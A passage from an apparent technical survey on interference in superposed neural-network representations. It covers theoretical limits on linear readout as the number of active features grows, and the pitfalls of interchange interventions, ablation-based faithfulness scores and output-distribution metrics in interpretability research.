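If interference follows a normal distribution, as the last two rows assume, it exceeds 0.5 about 0.2% of the time in the sparse setting, where 396 absent features could be misread as present, and 18% of the time in the dense setting, where 360 could be. At k = 40 the reader finds about 33 of the 40 features that are present, but two thirds of its detections are wrong. Adding an offset to remove each feature's average interference lowers the typical error only slightly, from 0.55 to 0.52.

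The normal approximation is crude when k is small. If every overlap had the same size, 0.087, four active features could add at most 0.35 to a reading, and an input with k = 4 would have no false detections. The code made of four copies of 100 perpendicular directions has the same mean squared overlap and typical interference, but each active feature gives three absent features a reading of 1, causing about 12 false detections per input. The upper percentiles of interference are therefore worth reporting alongside its typical size.

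Squared error also depends on how the readout is scaled. For evenly spread directions and independent features of equal variance, Shi and colleagues show that the best linear readout has a squared error m/d times smaller than reading each feature along its own direction. In the running example, this fourfold improvement comes from dividing every reading by 4. A feature at full strength then contributes 0.25 to its own reading instead of 1, but is no easier to distinguish from an absent one.

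### Features that alternate and features active together

An early study of superposition in language models, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* by Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), separates two kinds of interference. In alternating interference, feature A is present and feature B is absent, and the network must not respond to A as if it were B. In simultaneous interference, both are present, and the network must represent both rather than, for example, A at double strength. Alternating interference is easier to handle because a threshold can separate a partial reading from a full one. It is also far more common among rare features. If two independent features are each active 1% of the time, exactly one is active on 1.98% of inputs and both are active on 0.01%.

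*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) gives a formula for the error added when two features that share a dimension are active at once. Suppose a code stores a new feature opposite an existing one, as in the toy model, and both have strength 1 when active. If the new feature is active with probability p, storing it reduces the average squared error by p − p², compared with always guessing its average. If both features are active together with probability q, sharing the dimension adds 2q to the error. At p = 0.1, independent features have q = 0.01, so storing the new feature reduces the error by 0.09 and adds 0.02. If the old feature is active half the time that the new one is, q is 0.05 and the added error rises to 0.10, so storing the new feature increases the error overall.

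Phrases are an extreme case, because only one two-word phrase can end at a given token. Gurnee and colleagues searched the Pythia language models for neurons that respond to 21 compound terms such as "social security". Many neurons that seemed specific to one term responded to many unrelated phrases when the researchers checked a wider range of text. Three neurons in one layer each responded to "social security" but also to other inputs, sometimes more strongly. The sum of their activations still separated the phrase almost perfectly from everything else in the sample.

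The argument that thresholds can deal with alternating interference is about pairs of features, and it weakens as more features become active. All 65 false detections in the running example concern absent features, so they are alternating interference. A threshold of 0.5 would easily remove any one contribution of 0.087, but the sum of 40 such contributions often exceeds it.

### Weighting overlaps by how features occur together

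In a trained network, researchers can estimate interference from an SAE's dictionary and the strengths it reports. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, define the effective interference between latents i and j as

Iᵢⱼ = ρᵢⱼ πᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ.

Here ρ is the inner product of the two dictionary directions, π is the fraction of inputs on which both latents are active, and M is the average product of their strengths on those inputs. Two latents that are never active together have zero effective interference, however much their directions overlap.

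The three factors are worth keeping separate because different combinations can give the same Iᵢⱼ. With an overlap of 0.2, Iᵢⱼ is 0.01 whether the latents are active together on 5% of inputs with M = 1 or on 0.05% of inputs with M = 100. A mechanism might tolerate the frequent small disturbance but fail completely on the rare large one.

Costa and Tolooshams also total the positive and negative interactions separately, dividing each total by the average squared length of the reconstruction. Suppose all overlaps in the running example have size 0.087 and half of them are positive. The positive total is then about 0.13 if every input has exactly 4 active features and 1.7 if every input has 40. The negative total has the same size, so the net is close to zero in both settings and doesn't distinguish them.

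This measure has two drawbacks for studying a particular mechanism. It counts a pair only when both latents are active, so it omits false readings of absent features. It also uses the overlaps between dictionary directions, which may differ from what the network's own readouts pick up. A more direct estimate is eᵢ, with the SAE's strengths as xⱼ and the reading component's input weights as bᵢ. Researchers can compute eᵢ on each input and report results for inputs where latent i is active separately from the rest.

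A low estimate may also partly reflect the SAE's design. Costa and Tolooshams show that when an SAE has no bias and encodes and decodes along the same unit-length directions, training pushes latents that are active together towards right angles. In their experiments on Pythia-160M, latents that were active together overlapped less in SAEs with such constraints. Biases, adjustable encoder lengths and separate encoder directions allowed positive contributions to remain.

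### Comparing with shuffled co-activations

An interference estimate is high or low relative to what chance would produce. To measure that baseline, one can shuffle each latent's activation strengths across the inputs, independently of the other latents, and recompute the interference. Shuffling preserves how often and how strongly each latent is active but randomizes which latents occur together. If interference is lower on the real inputs than on the shuffled ones, the overlap is mostly between features that rarely occur together.

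The difference can be large. An idealised version of the toy network has two sets of ten features in ten dimensions. The directions within each set are perpendicular, and every input activates one whole set at strength 1, so the features that are present don't interfere with one another. After shuffling, each feature in the other set is active half the time, and the typical interference on a feature that is present is about 0.7.

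The real inputs are no easier for absent features, whose readings have a typical size of 1. A present feature has the same strength, so no threshold can separate the two. A single average over all features would hide this contrast.

Shuffling also evens out the active-feature count across inputs, because it breaks up inputs with many active features. To compare inputs at the same load, it is better to shuffle only among inputs with similar k.

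A quicker check is to measure only how often two latents are active together. *MetaSAEs* (2026) uses a measure called φ, which corrects for how often each latent is active. If two latents are each active on 10% of inputs, they would coincide on 1% by chance, and the standard φ coefficient would be 0. If they coincide on 5%, it is 0.44. This can identify pairs worth examining, but it ignores how much the latents' directions overlap and how strongly they activate.

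### Correlated features that help one another

Interference can also make a reading more accurate. In the simplest case, two features always occur together at the same strength x and share one dimension, each with a direction of length 1/√2. Reading either feature along its own direction gives the correct value x, with x/2 coming from the feature itself and x/2 from interference by the other.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) derives a general version for networks without a ReLU. If all the variation in the features fits into the layer's d dimensions, the interference on feature i under the best code is exactly (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)xᵢ, where xᵢ is the feature's strength minus its average. This is the part of the signal that the feature's own direction, wᵢ, leaves out because it is shorter than unit length.

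Prieto and colleagues converted text into lists of words to study this with realistic correlations and known features. Each sample merges 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and records which of 10,000 frequent words, the features, occur in it. A network like that of Elhage and colleagues compresses and reconstructs the list, and a version without the ReLU is again the baseline. They varied the number of dimensions and the weight decay, a training penalty on large weights.

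At 200 dimensions, words with related meanings had directions that clustered together. The clusters were weaker at 800 dimensions but returned with weight decay. Weight decay favors clustering because keeping m features at full length takes a total squared weight of about m, while projecting them onto shared directions takes only d.

The best evidence that interference helps comes from comparing how well the network reconstructs a word alone and in context. When "Beatles" was the only word in the input, the network barely reconstructed it. On the validation texts, the R² for "Beatles" was above 0.5 (1 means perfect reconstruction and 0 means no better than guessing the average). In 81% of the validation samples containing "Beatles", the network reconstructed it better than when it appeared alone, because words that tend to accompany it raised the network's output for it. When those words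 appeared without "Beatles", a negative offset and the ReLU suppressed the false output.

"Christmas" showed the same pattern, and words such as "December" raised its reading. When it appeared alone, it was reconstructed at only 0.2 of its true strength, so this arrangement makes reconstruction less accurate when a word appears outside its usual context.

Other words relied less on context, and the most frequent ones tended to have directions closer to right angles. Helpful interference could also occur alongside accurate linear reading. A decoder without a ReLU recovered the twelve months with an R² of 0.98, although no two of their directions were at right angles.

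These networks are far simpler than language models and use the same directions for writing and reading. Prieto and colleagues do not fully explain when helpful interference outweighs harmful interference. They also found semantic clusters and a circle of months in a two-layer transformer, which supports the geometry but doesn't show that context improves readings in that model.

Even so, the result matters for load curves, because errors need not rise with k, and short, simple prompts are not always the easiest to explain. In such a network, a mechanism that relies on the reading of "Beatles" would do poorly on an input containing only that word, where k is 1 and interference is zero.

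### Harmful and harmless interference

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* classifies interference by the sign of the overlap between features. Positive overlaps are harmful because they create false readings, while opposite directions are harmless. The paper trains toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to raise the network's error. In one experiment with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, the network dropped exactly the weak ones. Each kept feature's inner products with all the other features summed to about −1, while the sums for dropped features were between 0 and 2.

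These totals are weak evidence about harm from interference. A feature can have a total of −1 without having an opposite, as each of the three colours does (−0.5 − 0.5 = −1). The dropped features have directions shorter than 0.01, but the paper rescales them to length 1 before adding up the inner products, so their totals greatly exaggerate any effect on the network. The calculation also ignores which features are active together.

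The sign is more informative in combination with whether the feature is present.

| | Positive interference | Negative interference |
|---|---|---|
| Feature absent | A false reading if it exceeds the threshold | Harmless after a ReLU |
| Feature present | A reading that is too high, or a better reading of a weakly stored feature | A reading that is too low or zero |

The three colours show both effects of negative interference. Costa and Tolooshams also caution that the sign of Iᵢⱼ alone does not determine whether reconstruction gets better or worse.

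### When a total overstates the damage

Adding the absolute values of the contributions exaggerates the error, because many contributions cancel. With 40 active features and overlaps of size 0.087, the absolute values add up to about 3.5, while the typical signed sum is 0.55.

A signed sum can also be misleading when correlated features contribute to each other's readings. In the example with two features sharing one dimension, scaling the readout so that bᵢ·wᵢ = 1 doubles the reading from x to 2x. The formula for eᵢ then gives an interference of x, as large as the signal, although the original readout was exactly right. Measuring interference between correlated features therefore requires comparing the reading the network actually uses with the feature's true strength, where that is known.

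Some readers also measure features more accurately than a single inner product does. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* describes "explaining away", in which the evidence for one feature becomes weaker once another feature accounts for it. Suppose "cat" and "happy" have an overlap of 0.5 and only "cat" is active, at strength 1. The inner product is 1 for "cat" and 0.5 for "happy". A reader that subtracts the contribution of "cat" before reading "happy" gets the correct value of zero.

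*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) uses this idea in an SAE that selects latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before selecting the next. Its dictionary can contain closely aligned directions as long as they are not active on the same input. A single neuron in a language model computes only one inner product, so eᵢ applies to it directly. Several layers in sequence could in principle correct some of the interference.

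### What the SAE leaves out

Estimates from an SAE can also be too low. The SAE splits the activation h into a reconstruction and a residual r, and the network's readout responds to both:

bᵢ·h = zᵢ(bᵢ·wᵢ) + Σ zⱼ(bᵢ·wⱼ) + bᵢ·r, summed over j ≠ i.

An interference total computed from the latents leaves out the last term, which comes from the residual r. Suppose an SAE fails to reconstruct 10% of the squared length of h in the running example at k = 40. That squared length is about 40, so r has a length of about 2. If r is spread evenly over the 100 dimensions, a readout vector of length 1 picks up about 0.2 from it, less than half the typical interference of 0.55. If r lies along the readout vector, the error is about 2.

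Costa and Tolooshams identify a case in which this term vanishes. If the SAE assigns the best possible strengths to the latents it has selected, the residual is orthogonal to all of those latents' dictionary directions, so reading an active latent along its own direction picks up nothing from the residual. The term does not generally vanish for an SAE with a separate encoder, and there is no reason to expect it to vanish for the network's own readouts.

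Researchers can calculate bᵢ·r on every input, since they have both the activation and its reconstruction. Interpreting it is harder, because part of it may be interference from features the SAE missed, and part may be signal from feature i itself, whose strength a sparsity penalty tends to underestimate. It is safer to report this term separately at each level of k than to add it to the interference.

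The residual may also grow with load. If each latent represents one feature, a TopK SAE with K = 20 must omit at least 20 features from an input with 40 active. Its interference estimate would then be least complete on inputs with many active features, where an explanation is most likely to fail.

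## Where theory predicts that reading fails

Typical interference grows as √k, where k is the number of active features, so for any fixed tolerance, readings start to fail above some value of k. Several mathematical results estimate that value from the size of the layer. For a single layer, the estimates range from 4 to several hundred, depending on the kind of reader, how many features it must read, and whether it must succeed on every input or only on most.

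### Recovery by any decoder

Compressed sensing is a branch of signal processing that recovers a long list of numbers from a few measurements when most of the numbers are zero. For an activation vector, the list is the m feature strengths and the measurements are the d activations. Garg and colleagues use a classical result from 2006 as their baseline. It shows that, with suitable feature directions, the activations exactly determine every list with at most k nonzero strengths when d is k log(m/k) up to a constant factor.

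One decoder that achieves this picks the list with the smallest total strength among those that would produce the observed activation. In the three-colour example, a full red with a faint green, (1, 0.4, 0), gives the same activation as (1.2, 0.6, 0.2). If strengths cannot be negative, the list with the smallest total is the original, so the decoder finds the faint green that the inner product and ReLU missed.

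A single neuron takes only one inner product, so it can't carry out this search. The 2006 result therefore describes what the activation contains, which may be much more than the next layer can use in one step.

### Linear readout of every input

Garg and colleagues require every reading to be an inner product, bᵢ·h, that falls within a tolerance ε of the true strength xᵢ. This must hold for every feature and for every input with at most k active features whose strengths lie between −1 and 1. They prove that a width d of order k² log m is enough for m features, and that d must be at least of order (k²/log k) log(m/k). The width therefore has to grow almost as fast as k², whereas with a nonlinear decoder it needs to grow only in proportion to k, apart from a logarithmic factor. The number of features matters much less, since for a fixed k it can grow exponentially with d.

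The proof that k² log m dimensions are enough uses random directions. If every overlap between two directions is smaller than ε/k, then k active features can add at most ε to any reading, even if all their contributions have the same sign. Two random directions in d dimensions have an overlap of about 1/√d, and the largest overlap among all pairs of m directions is of order √(log m/d). Setting this equal to ε/k and solving for d gives a dimension of order k² log m/ε².

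The other proof has to cover every possible choice of directions and readouts. It starts from the matrix BᵀW, which has rank at most d and diagonal entries close to 1. By a theorem of Alon, such a matrix must have high rank if all its other entries are small. If d is too small, some pair of features must therefore overlap by more than ε/k. The same argument applies to any group of about m/4k features, so each such group contains an overlapping pair. By Turán's theorem from graph theory, there must then be so many overlapping pairs that some readout overlaps by more than ε/k with at least 2k features. At least k of those overlaps have the same sign, so an input that activates k of the corresponding features makes the reading wrong by more than ε.

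Adding an offset and a ReLU does not change the result. Garg and colleagues prove nearly the same lower bound for features that are either on or off, where the reader only needs a threshold that separates the two cases. An activation function that never decreases as its input rises never reverses the order of two readings, so it cannot separate cases that already overlap.

### Linear readout of a typical input

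The second proof uses a worst-case input. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, considers inputs chosen independently of the code. Vompa fixes the set of active features, then draws the directions at random and reads each feature along its own direction.

Interference on one feature then has a typical size of at most √(k/d), and the chance that it exceeds ε is at most 2exp(−dε²/2k). Multiplying by m bounds the chance that any of the m readings fails. Without noise, this chance is at most δ if

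d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ).

The required width is now of order k log m, with k in place of k².

Both results are correct because they guarantee different things. Vompa's δ is the chance of failure for one set of active features, while Garg and colleagues allow no failures on any set. Adding the logarithm of the number of sets to ln(2m/δ) extends the formula above to all sets. That logarithm is roughly k ln(m/k) when k is small, and multiplying it by the k in front turns k log m into k² log m. The extra factor of k comes from protecting against rare combinations.

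### A layer with 4,096 dimensions

Take d = 4,096, m = 100,000, a tolerance of 0.5, a failure chance of 1% and no noise. The typical-case formula gives

k ≤ 4,096 × 0.5² / (2 ln 20,000,000) = 1,024/33.6 ≈ 30.5,

so it allows 30 active features. For the worst case, Garg and colleagues show that with a chance of at least 1 − δ, all overlaps of a random code are below

μ = √(2(2 ln m + ln(1/δ))/d) = √(55.3/4,096) ≈ 0.116.

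The guarantee requires kμ to be below 0.5, so it allows only 4.

| Requirement | Largest k |
|---|---|
| All readings correct on every input, from pairwise overlaps | 4 |
| All readings correct on every input, from all sets of k features | 6 |
| All readings correct on a typical input | 30 |
| One given reading correct on a typical input | 96 |
| Exact recovery of a typical input by a nonlinear decoder | about 365 |

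The second row comes from adding the number of sets to the typical-case formula, as described above, and allowing for either sign of each strength. By this calculation, k = 6 requires about 4,000 dimensions and k = 7 about 5,200. The true worst-case limit of a random code cannot be much higher, because for a typical readout, the nine features with the largest positive overlaps would together add about 0.56 to the reading. A code can still read 99% of inputs correctly while failing on an enormous number of combinations, because there are more than 10¹¹⁷ ways to choose 30 features out of 100,000.

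The fourth row matters most for explanations of a particular behaviour. A mechanism that reads one feature doesn't depend on the other 99,999 readings being right, so the factor m drops out of the formula and the limit triples. The last row uses d ≈ 2k ln(m/k), for inputs whose strengths are never negative. This formula holds in the limit of very large layers, so 365 is a rough figure.

Except in the last row, these numbers are guarantees, and theory predicts that reading from a random code declines gradually as k exceeds them. If interference follows a normal distribution, the chance of any failure is about 0.05% at k = 30 and reaches the permitted 1% at about k = 36. Vompa tested this approximation with 40,000 simulated inputs for each combination of k, m and d, in layers of up to 512 dimensions and 4,096 features. The approximation became accurate when failures were rare. It predicts that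 about 4 of the 100,000 readings would be off by more than 0.5 at k = 60, and about 140 at k = 100.

Researchers rarely know m, but an error in it has little effect on the limit. With a million features instead of 100,000, the typical-case limit drops from 30 to 26. The tolerance matters far more because the limit depends on its square. If a mechanism had to distinguish a feature of strength 0.5 from an absent one, the tolerance would be 0.25 and the limit would be 7. Reserving half of the original tolerance for noise has the same effect, although Vompa notes that this is pessimistic because interference and noise seldom peak together.

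Interference also depends on how strongly each feature is active, so k stands in for the sum of the squared feature strengths. If 30 features are active, ten at strength 1 and 20 at strength 0.1, the sum is 10.2, and the interference is about that of ten features at full strength. Plotting fidelity against this sum as well as k could therefore be informative.

The gap between 30 and 365 leaves room for readers that work in several steps. Vompa argues that a standard SAE encoder reads linearly, and compares it with encoders that repeatedly correct their estimates. In Qwen3-4B, a language model, replacing the activations with a one-step TopK reconstruction raised the loss by 0.100. Matching pursuit, the method in *From Flat to Hierarchical* that works one latent at a time, raised it by 0.041. A different iterative encoder did about as well as TopK after 4 steps (0.098) and worse after 16 (0.132).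 In the image model CLIP, both iterative methods beat TopK. These results fit the idea that activations contain features that one-step readers miss. But the iterative encoders also use more computation and learn different dictionaries, so superposition may not be the reason for the improvements.

### Computing with features

Networks also combine features. The simplest combination is AND, in which a neuron responds only if features i and j are both active. If active features have strength 1, the inner product of h with wᵢ + wⱼ is 0, 1 or 2, plus interference, depending on how many of the two are active. A threshold of 1.5 separates the case where both are active from the others.

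Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, calculate the width at which one such neuron for every pair of features would work. The directions are random, every set of k active features is equally likely, and all the neurons read the same activation. With 100,000 features there would be about five billion neurons, so this is a test of what a layer makes available, not a model of a real one. When log k is small compared with log m, the required width depends on two choices:

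| | Threshold of 1.5 | Tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The expected number of errors goes to zero | 16 k ln m | 4 k ln m |
| Nearly every input has no errors at all | 8 k ln m | 2 k ln m |

The factor of 16 comes from pairs with one active feature, of which there are about km. Such a pair should score 1, so an error of 0.5 makes its neuron respond wrongly. The readout is a sum of two directions, so its interference has variance 2k/d. The expected number of wrong responses is roughly km × exp(−d/(16k)), which goes to zero once d exceeds 16k ln(km). This threshold is close to 16k ln m if ln k is small relative to ln m.

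Requiring no errors on nearly every input takes only half the width, even though it seems stricter, because the neurons share their readings. A pair's score is the sum of its two features' readings. The largest reading among almost m absent features is about √(2k ln m/d). Among the k active features, the largest deviation is about √(2k ln k/d), which is negligible here. Keeping the largest absent-feature reading below 0.5 takes 8k ln m dimensions. The expected number of errors is still large at that width because, on rare inputs, the reading of one active feature is unusually high and the neurons that pair it with many different absent features all fail together.

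Li and colleagues demonstrate this in a simulation with k = 1,024 and m = k⁶⁴. At 1.5 times the width needed for error-free inputs, all 4,096 sampled inputs were free of errors, but the expected number of errors per input was about 2.8 × 10¹⁹. They could simulate such sizes without constructing the code because only the most extreme readings determine the outcome. Likewise, when scoring a mechanism, its average error and the share of inputs on which it is exactly right can break down at different loads.

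Tuning the threshold reduces the required width by another factor of about four when m is vastly larger than k. False responses come from the roughly km pairs with one active feature, and missed responses come only from the k(k − 1)/2 pairs with two. Interference is more extreme in the larger group, so the best threshold leaves more of the space between 1 and 2 for that group and is close to 2 when m is vastly larger than k. The margin against false responses then rises from 0.5 to almost 1, and the required width is inversely proportional to the square of the margin. At k = 1,024, m = k⁴ and a width 35% above the tuned limit, the tuned neurons made no errors on 3,984 of 4,096 simulated inputs, compared with only 2 inputs when the threshold was 1.5. A researcher who replaces a network's learned offsets with midpoints could therefore greatly underestimate the load it can bear.

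These savings disappear as k grows. When log k is almost as large as log m, all four limits become 32k ln k. The layer with 4,096 dimensions and 100,000 features lies in between. At the middle of the transition, most inputs already have at least one error. The paper's more exact formulas put this point at a k of about 27 for AND with a threshold of 1.5, about 39 for AND with a tuned threshold, and about 94 for reading each feature separately with a tuned threshold. So a mechanism that combines features can fail at a load where its individual inputs are still readable.

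Combining features can also add to the load. Thirty active features form 435 pairs, so a later layer that stored the AND of every pair would have far more than 30 active features. As with reading, requiring AND to work on every set of active features raises the necessary width to order k² log m.

### The loss function and linear readout

A network can learn better or worse directions than random ones. Borobia and colleagues trained 400 small networks to measure this. Their main networks represent 2d on-or-off features in d neurons and read them back through an output layer. Some minimised the squared error (L²) and others the fourth power of the error (L⁴). A third group had random, untrained directions.

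To compare them, Borobia and colleagues calculate a frontier for each feature. This is the smallest number of active features at which some mixture of activations with the feature present equals a mixture of activations with it absent. When two such mixtures are equal, no linear readout can put all the activations with the feature above a threshold and all those without it below. The frontier need not be a whole number. A frontier of 7.4 means that a linear readout with a threshold works for up to 7 active features and fails for some input with 8. In the three-colour example, the frontier is 3 because all three colours together give the same activation as none.

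The table shows the lowest frontier of any feature in a network.

| Dimensions (d) | Random directions | Trained with L⁴ | Trained with L² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.16 | 4.49 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 4.43 | 6.02 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 6.24 | 8.04 | 1.01 |
| 400 | 8.91 | 10.51 | 1.07 |

Networks trained with L² loss had at least one feature that no linear readout could reliably detect when two features were active. Borobia and colleagues trace this to feature directions having unequal lengths. A feature with a very short direction ends up among mixtures of the others, even if no other feature points the same way. A plausible reason is that squared error penalizes a few badly represented features only lightly. An error of 1 on one feature adds as much to the loss as errors of 0.1 on 100 features under L², compared with 10,000 features under L⁴.

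The frontier describes only the worst feature and the worst input, but the L² networks also failed on ordinary inputs. At the three smaller widths, neither their own output layers nor fitted linear probes recovered the full set of active features on at least 95% of test inputs, even when only one feature was active. Like the L² networks, the toy models of Elhage and colleagues used squared error, so it is worth checking whether their features can be read linearly before treating them as a model of linear readout.

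Before training the networks with 400 dimensions, Borobia and colleagues recorded a prediction that their L⁴ frontier would be 10.79. The measured value was 10.51, 2.6% lower. The prediction came from a curve fitted to the three smaller widths, not from a capacity theorem. Because the curve had two adjustable parameters and was fitted to only three points, its success shows little more than that the growth is regular.

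For random directions, the frontier grew as d to the power 0.498, close to the square-root growth that a k² law implies. For L⁴ networks the exponent was 0.41, so the benefit of training may disappear as d increases. The L⁴ frontier was 42% above the random one at 50 dimensions but 18% above it at 400. All the networks trained for 50,000 steps, so the widest may have needed more training.

The general guarantees are also cautious in practice. For 800 features in 400 dimensions, the guarantee from pairwise overlaps allows only one active feature, but random directions with the best readouts permitted eight. The best readouts are not necessarily those with the least overlap. When Borobia and colleagues kept random directions fixed and trained only the output layer, the trained layer's mean squared overlap was 1.9 times the lowest possible value. At 200 dimensions, its task loss was still 4.5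 times lower than that of the readouts with the least overlap.

### Where trained networks depart from the assumptions

The lower bound of Garg and colleagues holds for any directions, but it applies only if every combination of k features can occur. In language, many combinations never occur, and a network doesn't need to read them correctly. The typical-case results depend on a stronger assumption, that the directions are random and unrelated to which features are active together.

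Trained networks don't assign features random directions, which can raise or lower the limit. The toy network with two sets of ten features could read a whole set with almost no interference, but the word networks of Prieto and colleagues gave related words similar directions. If ten related features are active together and a mechanism's readout has an overlap of 0.05 with each, they shift the reading by 0.5. Ten random features in 4,096 dimensions would typically shift it by about 0.05. Interference from k aligned features grows in proportion to k rather than √k, so a few related features can interfere as much as hundreds of unrelated ones.

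The released dictionaries have less even overlaps than random codes, and they also do worse when measured by the frontier. In each of the 40, some feature is certain to be linearly unreadable on some input once k reaches a value between 13 and 45. A random code of the same size reaches that point 4 to 40 active features later. At the L0 values people use with these dictionaries, nearly every feature fails the same test, even in the random codes. Linear readout therefore can't be reliable on every input at normal loads, so an explanation of a real model has to rely on the harmful combinations of features being rare.

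Neither typical-case result has been extended to learned directions. Vompa calls the link to language models speculative, and Li and colleagues leave correlated and learned codes as an open problem. For a real layer, the formulas are most useful for choosing which loads to test. In the 4,096-dimension example, prompts with k no higher than 20 would probably miss the predicted decline for unrelated features, while prompts with k ranging from 5 to 200 would cover most of it.

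## Raising the load and scoring a mechanism

A load curve requires a way to raise the load and a score for the mechanism at each level. Either choice can produce a decline unrelated to crowding. The task in *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) shows how this happens. A language model reads a list, for example of who loves what, and answers a question about one entry. Earlier studies with two or three entries supported a positional mechanism, in which the model finds the relevant entry's position and retrieves the answer from there. Gur-Arieh and colleagues varied the number of entries from 3 to 20.

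### Agreement under interchange interventions

On an ordinary prompt, several mechanisms may predict the same answer, and an interchange intervention can separate them. The researcher runs the network on a source input, records an internal state, and inserts that state into a run on a base input. In the proposed mechanism, the variable that the state supposedly holds also takes its source value. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) measures how often the two then agree:

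IIA = (pairs with the same output from network and mechanism after the swap) / (all pairs tested).

Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed their pairs so that rival mechanisms predict different answers.

| | List | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Ann: ale, Joe: jam, Pete: pie, Tim: tea | What does Tim love? |
| Source | Joe: ale, Ann: pie, Pete: jam, Tim: tea | What does Ann love? |

They take the source's state at the last token, before the model has retrieved an answer, and swap it into the base run. If that state holds the position of Ann's entry, which is second, the base run should answer "jam". If it holds the name Ann, the answer should be "ale". If it holds a pointer to the source's own answer, the answer should be "pie", and if the swap has no effect, it should be "tea". If the model answers "jam" on 60 of 100 such pairs, the positional mechanism has an IIA of 0.60.

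Swapping a whole activation vector also replaces every other feature at that token, so the base run continues with the source's load. Base and source should therefore have equally long lists and a similar k.

*PLOT* (2026) notes that a high score supports a mechanism only on the pairs tested. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) notes that swaps reach only internal states that actual inputs produce. A high IIA on three-entry lists is therefore no evidence about the states that occur with twenty-entry lists. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) adds that the score depends only on the mechanism's output, not on its variables or how they connect.

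The way researchers locate the state can also inflate IIA. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a rotation of activation space so that swapping a few of the rotated dimensions has the predicted effect. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) replaces the rotation with flexible non-linear maps and proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, some such map aligns any network with any algorithm for the same task. In the paper's experiments, these maps reached 100% IIA even on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Rotations came close to perfect alignment only in the fully trained model.

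When measuring a load curve, refitting a flexible map at every load could hide a real breakdown. Fitting the map at low load and keeping it fixed tests whether the original explanation still holds at higher loads. Refitting tests whether some explanation of the same form works at each load, and it needs a network with random weights as a control.

Inserted states may also be unnatural. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common interventions often push activations outside the range a network normally produces. The network may then give the predicted answer by a route it never otherwise uses. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested this by planting extra pathways in four language models. The pathways were silent on every benchmark prompt but could respond to unusual internal states.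 On a task about gendered pronouns, when DAS could use the more visible kinds of planted pathway, 81 to 100% of its successes depended mainly on them.

How often this happens in unmodified models is less clear. Liu and Chen's detector limits later neurons to the range they show in normal runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the decision disappears. It flagged at most 0.8% of successful interventions in GPT-2 and Pythia models. In Qwen2.5-7B, it flagged about 30% of successes in one experiment on subject–verb agreement, where DAS could not use the most obvious directions. The detector is unreliable when each neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual. Crowded inputs can produce many unfamiliar combinations, so a low flag rate at high load is only weak evidence that the problem is rare.

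Even when an IIA is sound, the explanation it scores can work on one group of inputs and fail on another. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, trained GPT-2 small to compute "(A and B) or C". One internal state seemed to hold the final answer, with an IIA of about 0.78. When they grouped inputs by whether swapping the state between them worked, the largest group consisted mostly of inputs on which "A and B" was false, so the answer was C. The state tracked only part of the computation. A load curve divides inputs only by load, so if scores at one load fall into two distinct groups, some other variable is probably responsible for part of the failure.

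### Faithfulness after ablation

When the proposed mechanism is a circuit, researchers test it by ablating everything outside it, replacing those activations with values that carry no information about the particular input. Mean ablation uses averages over a dataset, and resample ablation uses activations from another input. A common output measure is the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right answer minus its score for a wrong one. Writing L for the average of this difference, the normalised score, used for example in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), is

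faithfulness = (L_circuit − L_empty) / (L_full − L_empty),

where L_empty comes from ablating everything. If the full model has 4.0, the circuit 3.4 and the empty circuit 1.0, faithfulness is 2.4/3.0 = 0.8. The paper also ablates the circuit itself and leaves the rest intact. The same formula should then give a value near 0, or else other components can do the work too.

The score depends heavily on details of the ablation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-examined a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small for indirect object identification (IOI). The task is to complete sentences such as "John and Mary went to the shop, and John bought flowers for" with "Mary". The original study reported that the circuit recovers 87% of the logit difference. Using resampled activations instead of mean activations lowered the score, as did ablating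 at every token position. Ablating the connections between components, instead of whole components, raised it, with a median well above 100% in one version.

Mean ablation is also a problem in a load experiment because it can remove the load. Suppose components outside the circuit write the other features in the 400-feature layer at k = 40. Replacing their output with averages leaves a constant offset in each reading but removes the interference that varies between inputs, which has a typical size of 0.52. The circuit then runs with less interference than in the real network and may even outperform it. Resampling their output from an input with the same load preserves this interference.

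Same-load resampling also has a weakness. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) explains that patching between paired prompts misses components whose activations vary from pair to pair but not within a pair. For example, if both prompts always have 20 entries, patching would miss a component that responds to list length. Running both kinds of ablation helps expose both problems.

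Crowding may also shrink the full model's own logit difference, which is the score's denominator, and dividing by a number near zero produces extreme scores. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports a single prompt whose error score was 0.267 with a circuit of 31 connections but around 80 with a larger circuit, and attributes such extremes to normalisation.

The order of averaging and dividing matters for the same reason. If two prompts have full-model differences of 4.0 and 0.1 and circuit differences of 3.0 and 0.5, and L_empty is zero, dividing the average circuit difference by the average full-model difference gives 85%, while averaging the two prompts' percentages gives 288%. On a load curve, it is safer to average before dividing and to plot the unnormalised differences as well.

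### Similarity of output distributions

IIA counts only the top answer, but a mechanism can also predict how probability spreads over the alternatives. If the network's distribution is p and the mechanism's is q, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/qᵢ).

It is zero when the distributions match and infinite if the mechanism gives zero probability to something the network considers possible. Jensen–Shannon similarity (JSS) avoids the infinity by comparing both distributions with their average, r = (p + q)/2:

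JSS = 1 − ½KL(p‖r) − ½KL(q‖r).

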